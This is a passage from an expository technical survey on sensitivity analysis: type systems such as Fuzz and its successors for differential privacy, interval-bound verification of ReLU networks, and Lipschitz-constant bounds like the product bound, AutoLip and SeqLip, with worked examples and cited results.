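The central theorem, called metric preservation, says that these annotations are correct. If an expression has annotations r₁, …, rₙ for its variables, and the values of those variables change by s₁, …, sₙ, then the result changes by at most

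r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ + … + rₙsₙ.

For 2x + 3y, changing x by 0.1 and y by 0.2 changes the result by at most 0.8. The theorem covers every program that passes the type checker, so nobody has to write a new proof for each query.

Gaboardi, Haeberlen and colleagues (2013), in *Linear Dependent Types for Differential Privacy*, give a small example of the checker at work. The program applies the function 3z + 8 to the value 5x. The checker proceeds as follows:

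1. The expression 5x gives x the annotation 5.
2. The expression 3z + 8 gives z the annotation 3. The constant 8 adds nothing.
3. Applying the function puts 5x in place of z, so the checker multiplies 5 by 3 and gives x the annotation 15.

This bound is exact because the program computes 15x + 8. If the program then adds x once more, the checker adds 1 for the extra use and obtains 16, which is also exact.

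The query about patients combines four functions:

- over_40 : row → bool
- filter : (row → bool) → db ⊸ db
- size : db ⊸ ℝ
- add_noise : ℝ ⊸ #ℝ

The program is add_noise(size(filter over_40 d)), where d is the database. Adding one patient to d adds at most one row to the filtered database, which changes its size by at most 1. Each of the three steps has sensitivity 1 in the data it receives, and the program uses d once. The whole query therefore has type db ⊸ #ℝ, where db is the type of databases and #ℝ is the type of random real numbers.

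This type also means that the query is private. Reed and Pierce define the distance between two probability distributions as 1/ε times the largest difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. With this distance, a function with random output has sensitivity 1 exactly when it is ε-differentially private. A program that runs two such queries on the same database uses d twice, so it is 2ε-differentially private. One round of k-means, an algorithm that groups points into clusters, is 3ε-differentially private because it computes noisy totals of the two coordinates and a noisy count for each cluster.

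### Where Fuzz allows a branch

A tiny difference in age can change the answer of the test over_40 from false to true. The query still has sensitivity 1 because the distance between databases counts whole rows. Changing one patient's age from 40 to 40.001 removes one row and adds another, which is a change of size 2 however close the ages are. The test therefore doesn't need to be continuous in age, and it can have the unrestricted type row → bool. It does need to finish on every row. If it ran forever on one patient's row, an observer could tell whether that patient was in the database, so Reed and Pierce suggest a time limit for each row.

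Fuzz puts true and false infinitely far apart, so the function "is x greater than zero?" has no finite sensitivity, just as the step function has no Lipschitz constant. When a program branches on this test, the rule for branches gives x an infinite sensitivity bound. For example, the program "if x > 0 then x else −x" computes |x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. It still gets an infinite bound because the rule does not check whether the two branches agree at zero.

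Sorting needs comparisons, which Reed and Pierce provide through cswp (conditional swap), a built-in operation (a primitive) that the type system accepts without checking. It takes a pair of numbers and returns them with the smaller first. Its sensitivity is 1 under the sum distance, for the same reasons that bubble sort has a Lipschitz constant of 1. An insertion sort written with cswp uses each number once, so the checker assigns the whole program sensitivity 1. Reed and Pierce could also write bitonic sort, which takes on the order of n(log n)² steps for n numbers, but they left open whether merge sort, quicksort or heapsort could be written in Fuzz. Chaudhuri and colleagues had used their analysis to prove that merge sort written with ordinary comparisons is continuous.

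Fuzz accepts some programs with conditional branches, although Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote in 2011 that it would treat any such program as not robust, which amounts to giving the program an infinite Lipschitz constant. The insertion sort branches on whether a list is empty, and Fuzz accepts this because lists of different lengths are infinitely far apart. Reed and Pierce's histogram program branches on the edges of its bins, which are public, and the patient query has a comparison inside its filter. The criticism is right about guards that depend on a sensitive real number. Fuzz can give a finite bound for these only if someone has already built the branch into a primitive.

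However, a checker can bound many functions with only a few primitives. Reed and Pierce's list of functions with sensitivity 1 includes (x + |x|)/2, which equals ReLU. If |x| is a primitive, the checker counts two uses of x, halves the total and gets the correct constant, 1.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also prove a bound for a similar query, which counts the people over six feet tall. Their program contains the branch "if heights[i] > 6". They represent each person's presence by a number between 0 and 1, and bound the sensitivity to these numbers while the heights stay fixed. Changing these numbers cannot flip the guard, so the proof does not need their rule for branches that agree at the boundary. Fuzz's rule would also accept this branch if the heights had an unrestricted annotation.

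### Bounds that depend on values, and other norms

In Fuzz the annotations are fixed numbers. The type of a k-means program with two rounds bounds its privacy loss at 6ε, but one type cannot cover a program whose number of rounds is an input. Gaboardi and colleagues removed this limit in DFuzz, which allows variables and arithmetic in the annotations. Their k-means program takes the number of rounds i as an input, and its type bounds the privacy loss at 3iε. The checker verifies this formula once for all i.

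*Bunched Fuzz* (wunder, Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues, 2023) adds further ways to measure changes to pairs and vectors. If the two components of a pair change by 3 and 4, Fuzz can measure the overall change as the sum, 7, or the maximum, 4. Bunched Fuzz also allows the Euclidean distance, 5, and any other distance of the form (aᵖ + bᵖ)^(1/p), where a and b are the two changes and p is at least 1. Setting p = 1 gives the sum, and letting p grow without limit gives the maximum. A program may combine changes differently for different groups of variables, so the checker tracks the groups (the "bunches"). The Euclidean distance is useful partly because a common method of adding normally distributed noise relies on it. The spectral norms of a neural network's layers are also based on this distance.

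Fuzz's way of scaling privacy parameters works only for the strict form of differential privacy defined above. A looser form allows the guarantee to fail with a small probability δ. Toro, Darais and colleagues (2020) explain in *Contextual Linear Types for Differential Privacy* that when k rows change, δ becomes kδe^((k−1)ε) instead of kδ. With ε = 1 and three rows, this is about 22δ rather than 3δ. Their language, Jazz, therefore tracks privacy parameters separately from sensitivities and scales them only where scaling is valid.

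### Logics that compare two runs

Sensitivity concerns two runs of the same program on different inputs. An ordinary program logic describes only one run, and proves statements of the form "if Φ holds before the program runs, Ψ holds afterwards". *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017) explains that each statement in a relational logic describes two programs. These can be copies of the same code, with Φ limiting how far apart their inputs are and Ψ how far apart their outputs are. One such logic, apRHL, also tracks privacy loss. It can handle subtle algorithms, but experts have to write much of the proof by hand.

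*Fuzzi* (Zhang, Roth and colleagues, 2019) combines apRHL with an automatic checker similar to the one in Fuzz. In its language, also called Fuzzi, an annotation s on a variable x means that the values of x in the two runs differ by at most s. The checker's basic rules cover only branches and loops whose guards do not depend on sensitive data. For other code, an expert proves a property of the code once in apRHL and adds the result to the checker as a new rule.

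The example program computes a group's average income. Its bsum code clips each income to between −1,000 and 1,000 and adds up the results, so that one very rich person cannot dominate the total. This code branches on every income, which the basic rules do not allow. The expert's proof shows that adding or removing one person changes the sum by at most 1,000, and the checker then uses this fact wherever bsum appears. The noisy count has a privacy loss of ε = 1, as does the noisy sum with a noise scale of 1,000. Dividing the noisy sum by the noisy count adds no privacy loss, so the total is ε = 2.

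Clipping is also a common source of mistakes. Clipping a single number has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so programmers sometimes conclude that the clipped sum has sensitivity 1 too. But if one person's row replaces another's, the sum can change by the full width of the interval, here 2,000. Abuah built a checker, Forte, that rejects this mistake in Rust code. Forte works on programs that change values in place, which earlier type systems in this line did not allow when two names could refer to the same value. Abuah used it on parts of OpenDP, a widely known open-source privacy library in which written proofs cover only 14 of 68 trusted sensitivity formulas. Forte confirmed the library's constants for those parts. It also excludes branches that depend on sensitive data.

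### Average sensitivity of randomized programs

When a program makes random choices, the largest distance between the outputs of two runs can be much greater than the average distance. *Proving Expected Sensitivity of Probabilistic Programs* (Barthe, Espitau and colleagues, 2017) bounds the average, which depends on how we pair the random choices of one run with those of the other. Such a pairing, called a coupling, must leave the probabilities within each run unchanged. A program has expected sensitivity α if, for any two inputs at distance d, some coupling makes the average distance between outputs at most αd. The paper also allows a fixed extra amount β, which makes the bound αd + β.

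Barthe and colleagues' main example is stochastic gradient descent, a standard way to train machine learning models. The algorithm takes a set of n training examples and outputs the model's parameters. At each step, it picks an example at random and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on that example. To find how much one example can affect the result, they compare two training sets that differ in one example and couple the runs so that both always pick the same position in the list.

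At each step, the two runs pick the position where their training sets differ with probability 1/n, and their parameters then move apart by at most some amount γ. Otherwise both runs use the same example and, under suitable assumptions about the error function, their parameters move no further apart. The average distance therefore grows by at most γ/n per step and is at most Tγ/n after T steps. For 50,000 examples and 50,000 steps, this bound is γ, while the bound for runs that pick the differing position at every step would be 50,000γ. If the error function has Lipschitz constant L in the parameters, changing one training example changes the expected error on any example by at most LTγ/n.

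The logic's rule for branches is again restrictive. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Proving Expected Sensitivity of Probabilistic Programs with Randomized Variable-Dependent Termination Time*, note that the user must ensure that two nearby runs always take the same branch. *A Pre-Expectation Calculus for Probabilistic Sensitivity* (2019) has the same condition. This condition excludes the usual program for |x|, since −0.001 and 0.001 lead to different branches.

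Wang and colleagues instead extend the method to loops whose number of passes is random and depends on the input. For example, a loop may keep adding a random amount to x until x exceeds 1,000, so two runs with different starting values may stop at different times. Their method bounds the expected difference between the runs with a quantity that falls on average at each pass. It mostly leaves out ordinary branches, which they argue usually rule out a sensitivity bound anyway. That is true if the two branches do unrelated things, but not for the absolute value, the conditional swap or ReLU. The analysis by Chaudhuri and colleagues checks whether the branches agree at the boundary, but logics that require both runs to take the same branch can't use that agreement.

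### The same types for rounding errors

Like the analysis of sorting and shortest paths, most of these systems treat numbers as exact. *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (Kellison, 2025) uses types like those of Fuzz to bound rounding errors. In Kellison's language NumFuzz, a function's type includes a bound on the error that rounding adds to its result. If a step has sensitivity s and its input has an error of at most u, that error contributes at most su to the error in the result, and rounding in the step may add more.

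The type checker can use these bounds to reject a program that is not accurate enough. In one example, a function needs a routine for computing 2ˣ with a relative error of at most 2.17 × 10⁻¹⁹. The checker reports a type error when the function is given a routine that guarantees only 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶. A second language, Bean, bounds the backward error, which is the smallest change to the input that would make the exact program return the rounded result. Such a change does not always exist, and bounds for the parts of a program do not generally combine into a bound for the whole, so Bean has stricter rules about how programs may use variables.

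### Composition in types and in networks

When one Fuzz function feeds into another, the checker multiplies their sensitivities, just as the product bound multiplies the constants of a network's layers. Both methods are compositional, meaning they analyse each part once and then combine the resulting numbers. Because they combine only these numbers, they miss effects that cancel between parts. For the program 3(5x) + 8 − x, the checker adds 15 for the first use of x and 1 for the second, giving 16, but the true slope is 14.

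Both methods overestimate the Lipschitz constant of the tiny network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). Its output is always 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. Fuzz counts two uses of x and gives a bound of 2. The network has two hidden units, with input weights 1 and 1 and output weights 1 and −1. Each weight matrix has spectral norm √2, so the product bound is also 2.

The loss is often small in database queries, which chain together a few operations that mostly have sensitivity 1. The bound for a deep network is the product of many layers' constants, so it grows exponentially with depth if most of them are well above 1.

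## One branch and one small network: when interval bounds shrink with the input range

Interval arithmetic also analyses a program one operation at a time, but it computes a guaranteed range for the output instead of a bound on its slope. Each input is a range, and each operation takes ranges and returns a range. Adding [a, b] and [c, d] gives [a + c, b + d], and subtracting the second from the first gives [a − d, b − c]. Multiplying by a constant multiplies both ends, and swaps them if the constant is negative. ReLU never decreases, so we can apply it to the two ends. At a branch, the analysis follows one path if the guard has the same value over the whole range. Otherwise it runs both paths and takes the smallest range that contains both results.

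The final range is an interval bound. It contains every output the program can produce from the given inputs, but it may contain values that none of those inputs produce. If the range for the "cat" score lies entirely above the ranges for all other labels, the program answers "cat" for every input in the input range. Such a proof needs narrow bounds, so it matters whether the bounds narrow when the input range does.

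### A step and a ramp

The step function "if x > 0 then 1 else 0" outputs both 0 and 1 on a range from −t to t, because the guard is true for some of these inputs and false for others. The bound is therefore [0, 1] and can't be any narrower. Its width is 1 even if t is one billionth.

The expression ReLU(2x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is a neural network with one input and two hidden units. It computes a ramp, which is 0 for negative x, rises as 2x between 0 and 0.5, and stays at 1 from there on. On a range of width w centred on 0.5, with w at most 1, interval arithmetic proceeds as follows:

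1. 2x lies in [1 − w, 1 + w], and ReLU leaves this range unchanged.
2. 2x − 1 lies in [−w, w], which ReLU turns into [0, w].
3. The difference lies in [1 − 2w, 1 + w].

The bound has width 3w, while the true outputs fill [1 − w, 1], which has width w. For w = 0.1, the bound is [0.8, 1.1] and the true range is [0.9, 1]. The bound is too wide because the subtraction treats its two terms as independent. It combines the largest value of one with the smallest value of the other, but no single x gives both. To the right of 0.5, the bound is even looser, with width 4w although the output is always 1. But in both places, the bound shrinks to a single point as w goes to zero.

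### Why the bound shrinks for every ReLU network

The proof is short if we describe each range by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width. As Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write the rule, an affine layer with weight matrix W and bias b turns these into

centre Wμ + b and radius |W| r,

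where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The new radius of unit i is the sum of |Wᵢⱼ| rⱼ over all inputs j. It is therefore at most the largest input radius times the sum of the absolute values in row i. The largest such row sum is the infinity norm of W, written ‖W‖∞. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so it doesn't widen a range. Going through the layers in order gives

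output width ≤ ‖W₁‖∞ × ‖W₂‖∞ × … × ‖W_K‖∞ × input width.

For a given network the product is fixed, so the bound shrinks to zero as the input range does. The product also bounds the network's Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm, as the product of spectral norms does in the Euclidean norm. In the ramp network, both rows of the first matrix have an absolute row sum of 2, as does the single row of the second matrix, (1, −1). The product is therefore 4, which the bound reaches to the right of 0.5, although the network's true Lipschitz constant is 2.

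### Jumps matter, not branches

The conditional "if x > 2 then x/2 else −5x + 11" is continuous, with the value 1 at x = 2. On a range of width w centred on 2, the first path gives values between 1 and 1 + w/4, and the second gives values between 1 and 1 + 5w/2. The combined range is [1, 1 + 5w/2], which shrinks with w. A cruder analysis that applies both formulas to the whole input range gets a width of 5w, which also shrinks. If the constant were 12 instead of 11, the second path's values would start at 2, and the combined range would always be at least 1 wide.

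This works for any branch whose two paths agree where the guard changes between true and false. If the input range includes such a point, both paths' results contain the common value there, so the combined range is no wider than the sum of their widths. If each path has a shrinking bound, the whole conditional therefore does too. Division can keep bounds from shrinking even without a branch. *(Extended) Interval Analysis* (Brucker and Stell, 2025) defines the result of 1/x as the whole real line when 0 lies inside the range of x, because 1/x has no upper bound just above 0 and no lower bound just below it.

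However, a continuous program does not always have shrinking bounds. Consider

if x > 0 then y := 1 else y := 0; return y − y

This program always returns 0. On any range with 0 in its interior, interval arithmetic finds that y lies in [0, 1] and that y − y lies in [−1, 1], so the bound has width 2 however narrow the input range is. This happens because y jumps at 0 and interval arithmetic doesn't track that both terms of the subtraction are the same. It loses the same information for the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), but there the bound shrinks with the input range because each term is continuous. For an input range of width w, the bound is at most 2w wide.

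Ties in Dijkstra's algorithm cause a similar problem. In the earlier example, the distance of node T after one pass is either 7 or 8, but the final distance is always close to 7. An analysis that merged the two cases after each pass would discard the record of which node the algorithm had processed, and would keep a range from 7 to 8. Following the two paths separately to the end avoids this and also proves that y − y is 0, but the number of paths can double at every branch.

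In a ReLU network, every intermediate value is a continuous function of the input. This is a stronger property than having a continuous output, and interval arithmetic depends on it.

### Splitting the input range

If a bound over a whole range is too wide to prove a property, a verifier can split the range into parts and analyse each one. Suppose we want to prove that the ramp network never exceeds 1.1 for inputs between 0 and 1. A single pass gives [−1, 2], which is too wide. With N ≥ 2 equal parts, the highest upper bound falls to 1 + 2/N, so 20 parts are enough. Splitting only the parts that fail takes less work. The left half, from 0 to 0.5, gives [0, 1] without further splitting, so only the right half needs to be split into ten parts.

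The true maximum is 1, so the property holds with a slack of 0.1. If the output interval computed for each part of the input range is at most C times as wide as that part, proving a property with slack s over an input range of width w takes at most about Cw/s equal parts. Here Cw/s is 40. The output also never exceeds 1, but equal splitting can't prove this because there is no slack, and the upper bound with N parts, 1 + 2/N, is above 1 for every N.

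Ramon Moore, who set out interval arithmetic in a 1966 book, gave the general convergence theorem. Brucker and Stell proved a version of it in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. The theorem, for programs with one input, has three main conditions:

- On a single point, the analysis returns the exact output.
- A smaller input range never gives a result that extends beyond the result for a larger range containing it.
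- The bound on each part is at most C times as wide as the part.

If we split an input range of width w into N equal parts and combine the interval bounds computed on each part, the combined output range is at most 2Cw/N wider than the true one.

The third condition is about the analysis, and we can't replace it by requiring the program to be Lipschitz. The program that returns y − y has Lipschitz constant 0, but its excess width on the range from −1 to 1 stays at 2 for every N, because one part always contains both 0 and some positive numbers. Brucker and Stell state a lemma that assumes only that the program is Lipschitz, but the constant in the lemma can depend on N, so the lemma does not guarantee convergence. For the ReLU network, the product of infinity norms gives a C that is the same for every N.

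Verifiers of neural networks rely on the same argument. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) treats the two guarantees separately. Interval bounds are correct for most finite networks, but the proof that repeated splitting converges needs Lipschitz continuity. The paper's method also reduces the precision lost by treating related terms as independent. A symbolic interval stores each bound as a linear formula in the inputs, and uses plain numbers at a ReLU only when the ReLU's input could be either positive or negative. To the right of 0.5, both units of the ramp network are active, so the formulas give 2x − (2x − 1) = 1 exactly. A single split at 0.5 is then enough to prove that the output never exceeds 1, which equal splitting with plain intervals could not do.

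*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), which builds on symbolic intervals, notes that splitting becomes drastically less efficient as the number of input dimensions grows. Splitting the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image in half once gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶.

### Proof by sampling, and what testing assumes

With a Lipschitz constant, we can prove a bound from ordinary runs of the program. The ramp network has constant 2. We run it at ten inputs, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and none of the outputs exceeds 1. Every input between 0 and 1 is within 0.05 of one of these samples, so the output on that range never exceeds 1 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.1. No number of samples could prove this for an arbitrary program, because its output might jump between them.

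The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If we measure changes in the maximum norm, each sample at this spacing covers a cube with sides of 0.1. The unit cube then needs:

- 10 samples for one input;
- 10¹⁰ samples for 10 inputs, or just under three hours at a million runs per second;
- 10⁷⁸⁴ samples for 784 inputs.

Arranging the samples better would not help, since each covers only 10⁻ᵈ of the volume in d dimensions. Even sampling just two values per pixel would require about 10²³⁶ runs. A certified radius needs only one sample, but it covers only the neighbourhood of one image.

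Software testing relies on a similar assumption, usually without a constant. *Technical Perspective*, a short introduction published with the 2012 article by Chaudhuri and colleagues, gives the example of a program that computes correct square roots for 10, 100 and 1,000, which a tester would expect to work in between too. The introduction argues that testing works in practice because programmers naturally aim for continuity. Chaudhuri and colleagues write that random tests are more likely to cover a robust program's behaviour, because it has no isolated inputs where its output is very different from its output at nearby inputs.

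But a continuous function can have a tall, narrow spike between two tests. Even with a known Lipschitz constant, the bounds may be loose when the tests are far apart. Between 10 and 1,000, the square root has Lipschitz constant 0.158. If we know that the program has this constant too, we can conclude from the three tests only that its output at 550 is between about −40 and 81, while the correct value is 23.5. A local constant of 0.05 between 100 and 1,000 narrows this to between 9 and 33, which still allows a large error.

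A tester could also try to establish continuity by testing. The testing researcher Dick Hamlet argued in 2002 that continuity was a useful notion for software, but concluded, as Chaudhuri and colleagues quote him, that "it is not possible in practice to mechanically test for continuity" when programs have loops. Chaudhuri and colleagues also describe a later method by Jha and Raskhodnikova that only requires running the program. For a restricted class of programs, it distinguishes with high probability those that are 1-Lipschitz from those that are far from being so. This is weaker than a proof, so a sampling argument that relied on it would be only probably correct.

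### Choosing the samples one at a time

A grid wastes samples where the output is far from the limit. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, instead use the results so far to choose each new sample. To find the minimum of a function with one input, their algorithm first evaluates the function at the two ends of the range. From each value it draws a line sloping down into the range at rate K, where K is larger than the Lipschitz constant. The function can't go below these lines, so the height at which they cross is a lower bound on the minimum. The algorithm then evaluates the function at the input where the lines cross and draws new lines down from the result, which gives a sawtooth graph. It repeats this at the lowest point of the sawtooth.

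For the ramp on inputs between 0 and 1, with K = 3, the values at the ends are 0 and 1, and the lines cross at x = 1/3, at a height of −1. Sampling the ramp there gives 2/3, which raises the lowest points of the saw to −1/6. The lowest value found so far is 0, so the minimum lies between −1/6 and 0. The algorithm stops when this gap is smaller than a chosen tolerance. It finds the maximum the same way. Because the network is continuous, every value between the minimum and the maximum is the output for some input in the range.

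With several inputs, the algorithm nests the searches. For each value of the first input it tries, it searches over the second, and so on. If every search took 10 evaluations, searching over 8 pixels would take 100 million. Ruan and colleagues reduce the work by choosing the most promising subproblem at each step, but they show that the problem is still NP-complete and that its difficulty depends on the number of inputs that change.

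The number of neurons has much less effect on computing time, because the algorithm only runs the network. On a network with two inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons, it took 1.8 seconds. Sherlock, a verifier that translates the network into constraints for a solver, took almost eight minutes on a more powerful computer. Ruan and colleagues also tested seven image classifiers with between 5 and 19 layers, on images of digits reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. They let 8 of the 196 pixels take any value. For one image of a zero, they report that the network's confidence in the right answer stayed between 74.36% and 99.98%. For a different network and an image of a nine, the confidence could fall to 1.8%.

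These guarantees require K to be a true upper bound, but the practical version of the algorithm estimates K by multiplying the steepest slope between neighbouring samples by a factor above 1. Ruan and colleagues argue that this estimate eventually exceeds the true constant as the samples fill the range, but that isn't guaranteed for a search that stops after finitely many samples. For example, the network ReLU(2x) − 2 ReLU(2x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 between x = 0 and x = 1. Samples at the two ends give a slope of 0, so the estimated K is 0 and the search would stop at once with a maximum of 0, although the true maximum is 1. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same estimate. A proven constant would make the argument sound, but a larger K makes the search slower.

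### Training networks to have tight interval bounds

An image classifier has too many pixels for splitting or sampling to cover the input range, which leaves a single pass of interval arithmetic over the whole range. The resulting bounds are often too loose to prove anything about an ordinary network, so Gowal and colleagues train the network to have tight interval bounds.

For each training image, the training method computes ranges for the scores when every pixel may change by up to ε. It then takes the worst combination, which is the lower end of the correct label's range and the upper end of every other label's range. The training loss is a weighted average of the usual loss on the original image and the same loss on these worst-case scores. Training starts with ε = 0 and all the weight on the usual loss, then gradually increases ε and moves up to half the weight to the worst-case loss.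 The results are worse without the gradual increase in ε.

To compare two labels, they also subtract the corresponding rows of the last weight matrix, then compute a single range for the difference between the scores. This removes one source of looseness, because subtracting two separately computed ranges would treat the scores as independent.

Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as running the network twice. On a small network for MNIST, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds with the bounds, 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, and 2 minutes with an earlier method of provable training by Wong and colleagues. Gowal and colleagues checked how loose the bounds remained after training by comparing them with a much slower solver that is exact when it finishes. The table shows certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for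 which the verifier proves that no allowed change alters the answer. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Images | Largest change per pixel | Interval bounds | Slower solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 97.08% | 97.77% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 91.79% | 91.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 44.12% | 50.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 31.56% | 32.04% |
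| SVHN | 0.01 | 60.65% | 62.40% |

In most rows, the simple bounds prove nearly as much as the solver, but these networks learned weights that suit interval arithmetic, so we can't conclude that it is accurate for networks in general. These networks are also less accurate on unchanged images than ordinarily trained ones. On a version of the ImageNet photograph collection reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes, the error rate was 48.84% with ordinary training and 84.04% with interval training. The interval-trained network had a certified accuracy of 6.13% for changes of 1/255, well above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

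### What a single pass cannot prove

It is natural to ask whether better training could remove this cost. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that something is always lost, even with one input and three data points. The points −2 and 2 have a negative label and the point 0 has a positive one. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a perfect classifier would keep each label for every change smaller than 1. Such a classifier is easy to build. For example,

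f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

equals 1 − |x|, which is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside. But interval arithmetic on the range from −r to r puts each ReLU term in [0, r], so the bound for f is [1 − 2r, 1]. This proves that the output is positive only for r below 0.5.

Mirman and colleagues show that no ReLU network avoids this problem completely. If the output has the right sign for every change smaller than 1, then by continuity it must be 0 at both −1 and 1. Their main theorem then implies that some range strictly between −1 and 1 has an interval bound containing 0, so interval arithmetic cannot prove the positive label there. In the example, the two ReLU terms are (0, 1) at x = −1 and (1, 0) at x = 1, and both pairs sum to 1. On the range from −0.5 to 0.5, the interval bounds also allow the pair (0.5, 0.5), which has the same sum although no input produces it. The proof extends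 this argument to all the operations in a network.

Networks with one hidden layer have a stricter limit. It appears with points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, whose labels alternate. For any α between 0 and 1, if there are at least 2/α + 5 points, interval arithmetic cannot prove for any such network that every point keeps its label under changes of up to α. For α = 0.5, nine points are enough to rule out a proof. Yet for any number of these points, there is a network with one hidden layer that keeps every label under all changes smaller than 1.

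Mirman and colleagues offer these results to explain a gap in practice. In 2021, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 60%, while ordinary classifiers reached over 95% on unchanged images. The three-point theorem supports this explanation only partly. It rules out proving every radius up to the decision boundary, where the slack falls to zero, but it doesn't rule out proving, for example, 99% of that distance. An earlier result by Baader, Mirman and Vechev shows that networks with accurate interval bounds can approximate any continuous function, but not that training will find such networks or that they will be small.

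The theorem also applies only to a single pass over the whole range. If we cut the range from −r to r at zero, one of the two ReLU terms in f is 0 on each half. Interval arithmetic then gives [1 − r, 1] on both halves, which is exact, and two passes prove the label for every r below 1. An image classifier has hundreds of inputs and thousands of units that may switch on or off, so making all the cuts a verifier needs would usually take too much computation.

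## From a 4-layer network to ResNet-50: how loose the product bound becomes with depth

The product bound, which dates from 2014, requires no splitting or sampling and is valid for networks of any depth. But each layer's factor may be larger than necessary, and these errors multiply across layers.

### Why the layers' worst cases rarely coincide

A matrix stretches one input direction the most and maps it to some output direction. The product bound is exact only if, after ReLU, this output direction is always the one that the next layer stretches the most. In the earlier two-layer example, the directions differed, so the bound was 4.24 instead of 3.16.

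Scaman and Virmaux calculate how loose the product bound is in an idealized case. They assume that every weight matrix stretches one direction far more than all others, and that these directions are random and unrelated from layer to layer. Let u be the unit vector that comes out of one layer, and let v be the direction that the next layer stretches most. Without ReLU, the overlap between u and v is the sum of the products uᵢvᵢ, which is close to zero in high dimensions because positive and negative terms cancel.

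ReLU multiplies the slope in each coordinate by 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. The worst activation pattern keeps the positive terms and removes the negative ones. As the number of dimensions grows, the sum of the remaining terms approaches 1/π, or about 0.32. The product bound uses 1 instead of this sum, so it is too large by a factor of at least about π for every activation layer. For five weight matrices with four activation layers between them, the factor is at least about π⁴, or 97.

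This calculation also shows that ReLU can raise a network's Lipschitz constant by switching off terms that would have cancelled others. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x| and has constant 1, but without ReLU the same network computes x − x, which is always 0.

### Why not compute the exact constant?

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute it for all such networks in time polynomial in their size.

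A network that simply adds up its hidden units shows where the difficulty lies:

f(x) = ReLU(w₁·x) + ReLU(w₂·x) + … + ReLU(wₙ·x).

Where only some units are active, the slope of f is the sum of their weight vectors wᵢ. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, every combination of active units occurs for some input. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the length of the longest sum of some of the wᵢ. The number of combinations doubles with each added unit. Scaman and Virmaux show that a known NP-hard problem, maximizing a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, can be written in this form.

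NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and exact methods work on some small networks. For large networks, a verifier has to use an upper bound instead.

### AutoLip and SeqLip

Scaman and Virmaux extended the product bound to any function that automatic differentiation can handle. Automatic differentiation, which computes the gradients used to train a network, breaks a function down into simple operations. Their algorithm, AutoLip, goes through these operations in order. For each input of an operation, it multiplies the operation's largest slope in that input by the input's own bound, then adds the products. Fuzz follows a similar rule when it bounds the sensitivity of 2x + 3y.

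For example, in ln(1 + e^(x/2)) + |x/2 − ω sin x| with ω > 0, the first term has a slope of at most 1/2 and the second at most 1/2 + ω, so AutoLip returns 1 + ω, the exact Lipschitz constant. For a plain ReLU network, AutoLip returns the product bound.

The matrix of a convolution is often too large to write out, so AutoLip estimates its norm with the power method. This method repeatedly applies the matrix and its transpose to a vector, which turns the vector towards the direction that the matrix stretches most. After finitely many steps, the estimate may be slightly below the true norm, so a certifier has to allow for the remaining error.

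A second algorithm, SeqLip, accounts for how well neighbouring layers line up. It splits the stretching done by each inner weight matrix into two equal factors and assigns one to the activation layer before the matrix and the other to the activation layer after it. For each activation layer, it then finds the pattern of active units that gives the largest norm for the two adjoining factors together. The product of these norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. This bound can still be too large, because SeqLip chooses each pattern separately and there may be no input that produces them all.

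With 20 units in a layer, SeqLip can try all 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux use a greedy search, which may miss the worst pattern. Its error was at most 1% wherever they could check it, but its result is an estimate rather than a proven upper bound.

### Measurements from 2018

To see how loose these bounds are, Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer on 15,000 points of a synthetic function. Because the networks had only two inputs, they could evaluate the slope on a fine grid, and the largest value they found should be close to the true Lipschitz constant.

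| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search | Product bound divided by grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

Between 4 and 10 layers, the grid-search value rose by a factor of 2.6 and the product bound by a factor of 583. Each activation layer loosens the product bound by a factor of between 1.7 and 2.2, which is less than π but compounds quickly.

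SeqLip improves the bound for 10 layers by a factor of about 8. In the idealized case, the factor would be π⁹, or about 30,000. Trained networks do not fit the assumptions behind that figure, because their layers may stretch several directions by similar amounts and the directions in neighbouring layers are not independent.

The bounds grew even faster for convolutional networks trained on MNIST. The product bound was 174 for 4 layers and 4.5 million for 10. For the 10-layer network, the greedy version of SeqLip gave a bound of about 820,000, while the steepest slope a random search found was 108. Scaman and Virmaux think the search probably missed steeper points.

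They also analysed AlexNet, whose product bound was 36.2 million. Greedy SeqLip gave an estimate of about 5.5 million, but it used only the 200 largest singular values of each layer, so this figure is not a proven bound either.

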